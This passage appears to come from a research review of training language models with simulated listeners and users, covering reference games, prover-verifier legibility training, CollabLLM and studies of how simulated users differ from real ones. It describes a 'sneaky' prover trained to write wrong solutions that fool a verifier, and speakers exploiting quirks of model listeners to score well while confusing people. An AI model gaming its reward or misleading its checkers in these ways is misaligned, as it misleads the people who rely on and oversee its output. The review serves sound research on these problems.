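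By that point both listeners were choosing less accurately than at the start of training, because colours alone are often not enough to identify a photograph. B's accuracy had fallen more than A's. The speaker had become highly specialised and worse at communicating with both listeners, which the reward allowed because it measured only the difference in their accuracy. Singh and colleagues used only simulated listeners, but an ordinary listener reward doesn't penalise a speaker for confusing people either.

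### Updating the speaker during a conversation

The most direct way to adapt to a person is to learn from that person. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, updated a captioning network's weights after every turn of a game with a human partner. The game had four photographs, and each was the target six times. After each turn, the program took six small training steps to increase

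log P(u|t) + 0.1 × log P(t|u) − 0.5 × KL

where u is the description and t the photograph it referred to. The first term makes the description more likely for that photograph. The second makes it point to that photograph rather than the other three. The KL penalty, computed on unrelated pictures, keeps the network from forgetting ordinary English while it learns one person's habits. The program also rehearsed earlier turns and trained on the noun phrases within each description. After "two men are sitting on a bench" had worked, for instance, the network learned that "two men" and "a bench" might work too.

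In the main experiment, the person was the speaker and the network was the listener. The photographs were hard for the network to tell apart. Over the six repetitions, its success rate with 57 people rose from 37% to 93%. A copy of the network that didn't adapt stayed slightly above chance (25%) on the same descriptions, so the gain can't have come from people learning to write for the network.

An appendix reports the reverse arrangement, with 53 people listening to the network. It began with captions such as "a living room filled with lots of furniture" and after a few turns wrote just "living room". People still picked the right photograph at a high rate. Shortening the captions this way required training on noun phrases. In simulations without it, the captions didn't get shorter, and a plain length penalty only cut off the ends, leaving fragments such as "a group".

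This test involved real human listeners, but it was easy because the photographs showed different kinds of thing, such as a beach and some zebras, and people could identify them from the start. The experiment shows that people can follow a speaker as its descriptions get shorter, but not that adapting can repair a misunderstanding. The network didn't update after a wrong answer. It's also unclear whether the short captions were suited to a particular partner, since almost anyone would understand "zebra".

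### Explanations for people who don't know birds

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, applied listener adaptation to explaining the decisions of an image classifier. The speaker lists up to six claims about a picture, such as "black wing: yes", and the listener has to guess the classifier's answer without seeing the picture. The speaker learns to prefer lists that score well on

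accuracy of the claims + α × P(listener guesses the classifier's answer)

After each round of training, the listener learns from the speaker's new lists, so it is a joint listener. With 200 bird species, it guessed correctly 53% of the time, compared with 13% for a listener trained with a speaker whose only objective was to make accurate claims (α = 0).

The researchers adapted the lists to an audience by making the simulated listener less certain whenever the claims strayed from its preferred topics. One version, the topic speaker, learned to favour colours, patterns and the head over the bill, tail and overall shape, which most people might find hard to judge. In a similar test with chest X-rays, the speaker learned to use medical terms for a simulated doctor and everyday words for a simulated patient.

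The paper then tests whether the results carry over to people, in a section titled "Good accuracy of listener models implies good accuracy of human listeners". Forty people learned to recognise five species from photographs and then identified birds from lists of claims alone. Overall, they did better with lists from speakers trained with a listener, especially the topic speaker, than with lists that were merely accurate, which is good evidence that the method helps people.

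The claim in the heading needs more than this. The researchers picked the five species in order of how well the model listeners did on them, while also looking for a balance of shared and distinctive features. The model listeners' accuracy on these species was between 83% and 100%, far above the 53% average for all 200. A study that includes only high model scores can't show whether human success falls when the model's does. Within the narrow range that remains, the two don't go together. The appendix discusses three of the species in detail:

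| Species | Speaker | Model listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | No topic preference | 100% | 52% |
| American goldfinch | Topic | 96% | 79% |
| Black-and-white warbler | No topic preference | 100% | 71% |
| Black-and-white warbler | Topic | 87% | 94% |
| Wilson's warbler | No topic preference | 83% | 60% |
| Wilson's warbler | Topic | 96% | 36% |

For all three birds, people did worse with the speaker that scored higher with the model listener. This reversal may be partly chance, because the figures are rough: each human score is based on about 32 answers, and each model score on only about a dozen test photographs per species. The model listener outscored people on most rows, which is more striking because it chose from 200 species and people chose from five.

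For the goldfinch, the speaker without a topic preference listed a yellow belly, yellow underparts and a black eye, which fit Wilson's warbler equally well. The topic speaker added the black wings and black forehead that set the goldfinch apart. The model listener may have identified the bird without those details because the speaker tended to give similar lists for every bird of a species. A listener trained jointly with the speaker can learn such a list as a label, much as the jointly trained captioners formed private conventions. The people in the study, however, had to match the claims to a bird.

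The topic preference did harm with Wilson's warbler, because the topic speaker had learned to leave out claims about the bill, which Teneggi and colleagues found had helped people recognise the bird. The researchers had based the preference on their own guess about what people find difficult, and they used the same preference for all 40 participants. They conclude that developers should collect data from people to model their preferences.

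### Forming conventions with a partner

Human pairs settle on shorthand such as "the usual place" without any special training. According to Vaduguru and colleagues, the human games collected for *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) show that meanings become stable within a pair but diverge between pairs. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) notes that an expression agreed with one partner can slow down or confuse another. A convention that works very well for the pair who formed it can therefore work poorly for the average listener.

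Large models keep the whole conversation in their input, so in principle they could form conventions without changing their weights. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models as speakers in a game with four similar photographs, each described six times. Given only the rules, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, while the two open models repeated themselves. When told to shorten their messages, the three commercial models did so but kept introducing new words, which a listener would have to interpret each time. They produced short, stable descriptions only when the instructions also told them to reuse words from earlier messages and then keep using the resulting descriptions.

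In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention more than once, and trained models to prefer the shorter later mention over a repeat of the longer first one. In a text-only game about household objects, the trained models' messages became up to 26% shorter over six repetitions, and the listener's accuracy rose.

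Both studies measured the speakers' success with a model listener, GPT-4 in one and GPT-4o-mini in the other. The researchers justified this on the grounds that the models perform nearly as well as human listeners. However, when the photographs changed places every turn, GPT-4 was about 91% accurate on human descriptions, compared with over 99% for people. It matched people only when each photograph kept the same label throughout, which let it link a phrase to a label without looking at the picture. The speaker tests used fixed labels, so a phrase that no longer described the photograph might still have counted as a success.

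### Partners who are both models

The main objection to much of this research is that adapting to a simulated listener brings back the original problem. The speaker now uses a model of one imaginary person instead of a general model of people, and it can exploit the errors in either model.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this objection. Pairs played 50 turns with ten tangrams, alternating who described and who chose. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5. Both players saw the right answer after each turn.

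| Pair | Success, first ten turns | Success, last ten turns | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 at the end |

The two copies of GPT-5 didn't understand each other well at first, but they built up a shared way of describing the figures and ended with better scores than people. A test of GPT-5's ability to adapt that used a second GPT-5 as the partner would have found it nearly perfect. Pairs of GPT-5 and a person were wrong about three times in ten at the end. That error rate covers turns in both roles, so it doesn't isolate how well people understood GPT-5's descriptions.

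People mostly described the figures by what they resembled, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 relied heavily on geometry, so the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions over the game. Its descriptions became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Its success with people improved only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs, although two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions still reached very high accuracy. Style was therefore only a small part of the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to interpret what they see in similar ways, which instructions about wording can't teach. They ran these first games in October 2025, and newer models may do better.

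Vaduguru and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their speaker had practised only with a model listener, yet people understood it better as the game went on. By the fourth repetition, people responded 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams. Some of the speedup came from familiarity with the pictures, but people were slower with speakers that hadn't learned to be brief. Practice with a model listener can therefore prepare a speaker for people. The two studies don't contradict each other, because GPT-5 had no such practice and its games used ten figures instead of four.

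The objection is strongest when every response is simulated, as in the work on vocabulary, subject knowledge and greyscale vision. It is weaker when the speaker reacts to a real person's choices, because each wrong choice is evidence about that person. But one choice among four pictures provides at most two bits of information and doesn't reveal which word caused the trouble, so the speaker still depends mostly on what it assumed beforehand.

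None of these studies took descriptions adapted to one person and tested them on another. If both people understood them equally well, the speaker would have become clearer in general without learning anything about its partner. Shortening "a living room filled with lots of furniture" to "living room" may well be an example of this.

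## Long answers trained on simulated readers

In a reference game, a listener shows what it understood by picking an item. But a reader can accept a language model's answer, which may run to several paragraphs, without showing whether they followed it. Researchers have used model listeners to score these answers in two ways. The listener can check the answer, which scores well if the check comes out right, or play a user who wants something from the conversation, in which case the text scores well if the user gets it.

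### Maths solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without a listener, rewarding it only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

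Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with the starting model's, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, says the contractors made nearly twice as many errors. Length may explain some of these errors, since a reader with 45 seconds can't check three versions of a calculation as carefully as one.

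The remedy, checkability training, adds a much smaller model as the listener. This verifier gives each solution a score V for how likely it is to be correct. The large model, called the prover, is told to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky one should write wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Each round has two steps:

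1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover starts again from its original weights and learns to earn more reward from the new verifier.

The reward for one solution is

R = s × (V − V̄) if V > V̄, and −1 otherwise

where V̄ is the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. The sign s is +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and −1 if it doesn't.

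The sneaky role makes private conventions harder to keep. If helpful solutions earned high scores through a stock phrase, the sneaky prover could copy it, and the verifier would learn to ignore it in the next round. In the first round, a very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly by the end of training, but in the last round it did little better than chance.

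The main human test collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they did as well with these as with the starting model's. The prover's accuracy also rose, but OpenAI reports that the gain was only half that from training on correctness alone. This lost accuracy is known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the prover and 80% for training on correctness alone, which implies that the starting model solved roughly 40%.

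The reward may cause part of this loss. A correct solution that the verifier scores below average for convincingness earns −1, while a wrong one that scores slightly above average is penalized very little. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because training went worse when they put correctness first.

They also tried a plain listener reward, in which the prover was assigned no role and its only reward was the verifier's score. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. That result comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. If it holds up, the correctness labels and the sneaky role matter as much for human readers as the listener does.

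The main study shows that people could check the solutions quickly, but not that they could use the method on a new problem. It also leaves out problems for which the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round.

### What followed the 2024 result

Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the model's working from the explanation it gives to readers, and Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They note that the model in that version could not reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its accuracy. The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and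 more structured, but no people judged them.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took 84,396 reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, from 12 models. They cut the traces off at various points and had two small models continue from there. A trace scored well if the small models often reached the right answer across the cuts. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length.

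The full results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, came first. Different small readers ranked the traces in nearly the same order, so the measure is stable. However, all the readers were language models, so their agreement doesn't show that people would agree.

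### A reward for how the conversation turns out

A solution to a maths problem can be checked on its own, but many requests are vague at first, and the best reply may be a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward a reply for what happens after it. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for a reply is

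reward = average of R(conversation) over simulated continuations

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task success term compares the final result with a reference, such as the article the simulated user wants. The second term penalises length, which guards against the long-windedness that rewarding success caused in referring expressions. Another language model scores interactivity.

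In one example, the user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant writes one that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user wanted. The trained assistant first asks about such choices. A reward based only on the immediate reply would give this question no credit for task success, because the reply contains no program. A reward that covers the next two turns can include the better program that follows.

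The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person worked with one of three assistants for at least eight turns to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. The next table compares the trained assistant with the untrained one. The simulated figures cover document writing and use the version with the highest interactivity score.

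| | With simulated users | With real users |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Similarity to the target article (BLEU): 32.2 → 36.8 | Rated very good: 39.3% → 56.9% |
| Engagement | Interactivity score from a model: 46 → 92 | Found it highly engaging: 42.6% → 63.8% |
| Effort | Tokens from the assistant: 20% fewer | Time spent: 10.4% less |

Wu and colleagues report a 17.6% rise in user satisfaction. The training helped people in all three respects, even though it used only a simulated user. The sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable because the measures differ. The abstract's larger simulated gains, 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity, are averages that include programming and mathematics, which people didn't test. For documents alone, task performance rose 5.1% over the best alternative, an untrained assistant prompted to ask questions.

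The results for that alternative also differ on effort between simulated and real users. With simulated users, it produced 12% fewer tokens than the plain untrained assistant, but real users took about 6% longer with it (calculated from the published time savings). Participants complained that it kept asking the same questions. A simulated user can answer a repeated question without getting tired of it, and a token count barely reflects a real user's annoyance.

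### The same assistant with two simulated users

The *CollabLLM* study doesn't show whether a more realistic simulated user would have helped more. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same small assistant several times and changing only the simulated user. One was a 14-billion-parameter language model told to act like a user. Another was the same model further trained on what real people wrote to ChatGPT. In both cases, two other language models scored the conversations, and those scores were the reward.

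Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn. The first three rows below show the model judges' scores out of 100. The last row shows how often people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one.

| Conversation partner | Untrained | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
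| Fitted user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fitted user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points in tests with the same role-player but had no detectable benefit for people. An evaluation with the role-player would also have rated the two trained assistants equally, although people preferred the second in 57.3% of direct comparisons. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to a distribution shift between training and use. They say the role-player behaved unrealistically, so the assistant got little practice with the kinds of conversation that real users produce.

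The held-out fitted user was a better test, but it still overestimated the assistant trained with the role-player, showing a 12-point gain that people didn't notice. Some of this difference may be because the simulated conversations covered many subjects, while people only did writing tasks.

*CollabLLM* also used a role-player, yet people benefited. The two studies used different assistants, role-players and rewards, and only *CollabLLM* compared the final result with a reference. Of the assistants that Suh and colleagues trained with role-players, people tried only the one trained with the simplest. Model judges rated assistants higher when the role-player started from real opening messages or had varied personalities, but still below the assistant trained with the fitted user. Role-players can be useful, but a high score with one is weak evidence that people will benefit.

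Fitted user simulators can supply the reward as well as the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated users to rate each reply before answering it. As a reward, these ratings worked about as well as separate model judges and cut the computing needed by more than half. But the simulated users learned to rate from labels produced by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had inferred real users' satisfaction from their conversations, so their ratings are based on another model's interpretation of what people felt.

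### How simulated users differ from real ones

The largest direct comparison of human and simulated users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In 165 customer-service tasks, 451 people and 31 simulated users played the same customers and talked to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The agent looked better with most general-purpose models as users than with people.

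An automatic check of the shop's or airline's database determined whether the agent had succeeded. Human customers judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. The comparison therefore shows that agents passed the check more easily with simulated customers, which may not mean that customers would have been more satisfied.

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) looked at real conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. In 1,777 of them, both the real user and GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, wrote a next message. The table combines results from the two studies.

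| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Objects after a challenge | 20.5% | 27.1% (GPT-6 Luna) |
| Objects after an endorsement | 8.2% | 27.1% (GPT-6 Luna) |

Simulated customers tend to give all the details at once, while a real customer may just ask for help with a return. An assistant trained on complete requests gets little practice at finding out what is missing.

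**Willingness to correct the system.** The two studies seem to disagree, probably because the simulated users were reacting to different things. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers who received poor service accused the agent less than real customers did and more often tried another approach. Luna disputed statements it considered false, and it objected more than real users did. Newer models don't all behave like Luna. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 objected more after a challenge than after an endorsement, as people do, but they objected to as many as half of the challenges.

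**Knowledge.** When the assistant endorsed a user's belief, Luna objected 16% of the time if a model judge rated the belief correct and 58% if it did not. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. The judge came from the same model family as Luna, so some of the beliefs counted as errors may only be ones that both models disagree with.

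Simulated users stay in conversations that real users would abandon. *Wrong Together* (2026) cites this "disengagement deficit" across model families. The human tests of trained assistants couldn't detect the problem because participants had to stay for at least five turns in one study and eight in the other.

Simulated users can also match some groups of people less well than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. On the tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated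 runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Part of that difference is probably chance, because the researchers picked the tasks for those failures, and the agent might have succeeded in a sixth run.

Using several simulated users may help a little. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulated users with real users in coding and writing and finds a large gap in behavior. It reports first steps towards closing the gap by combining pairs of simulated users that behave differently.

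*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports the most favourable result, using 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. When simulated users were given a profile of a person's background and style, their ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.7. That may be good enough for a rough comparison of assistants. It is weaker evidence that the ratings would be reliable for training, since the fixed captioning listener also matched people well until it was used as the reward.

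### What a stronger reader changes

Many of these differences arise from what the reader can do without help. Suppose an assistant explains how to calculate a monthly loan payment. The invented figures below give the probability that a reader gets the right payment from each version of the explanation.

| Explanation | Strong model | People | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the conversion from yearly to monthly interest | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
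| Includes the conversion | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Also spells out every multiplication | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Including the conversion lowers the loss, −log P(right payment), by 0.59 for people but by only 0.01 for the strong reader. Even a small length penalty would therefore make an assistant trained with the strong reader leave the conversion out. Training with the weak reader instead favours the third version, which people find tedious and follow slightly less well. In both cases, the reward selects text that suits the simulated reader rather than the intended audience.

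The evidence for this from long answers is limited. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size and found that training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, the prover produced nonsense, including a solution that gave a father's age as 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, answers were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Another possible reason is that such a verifier needs less explanation, but the study doesn't separate the two. The settings also may not have suited the largest and smallest verifiers, and the human results for the largest one come from the flawed pilot.

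Shorter texts provide clearer evidence that models can recover meaning that people can't. In the captioning experiments, ALBEF identified pictures from broken English that confused human readers. It is plausible that the same happens with long answers from current models, since stronger models can fill in more missing steps, but this is an inference.

A stronger model could also be better at predicting people, including where they would get lost. But that skill is different from understanding the text, and a listener reward doesn't require it. In the loan example, the ideal listener would compute the right payment and still report 0.50 for the first explanation.

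In Suh and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the fitted user model from 14 to 32 billion parameters made it better at predicting real messages. The assistant trained with it beat the untrained one in 75.0% of comparisons, up from 68.4% with the smaller user model. Replacing a role-playing user model with a larger and newer one brought no significant gain (63.3% against 61.3%). Models judged these comparisons, so the results don't show how much people would benefit. But in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, four models specially trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour resembled people less than the best general models did, probably because they had trouble following the detailed task instructions.

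Telling a strong model to act less capable has had mixed results. Huang instructed Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to respond to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then corrected the user's own mistaken beliefs 41% of the time, down from 57%, but it still objected to 52% of the challenges that the judge considered wrong, down from 54%. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a personality based on their findings about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.
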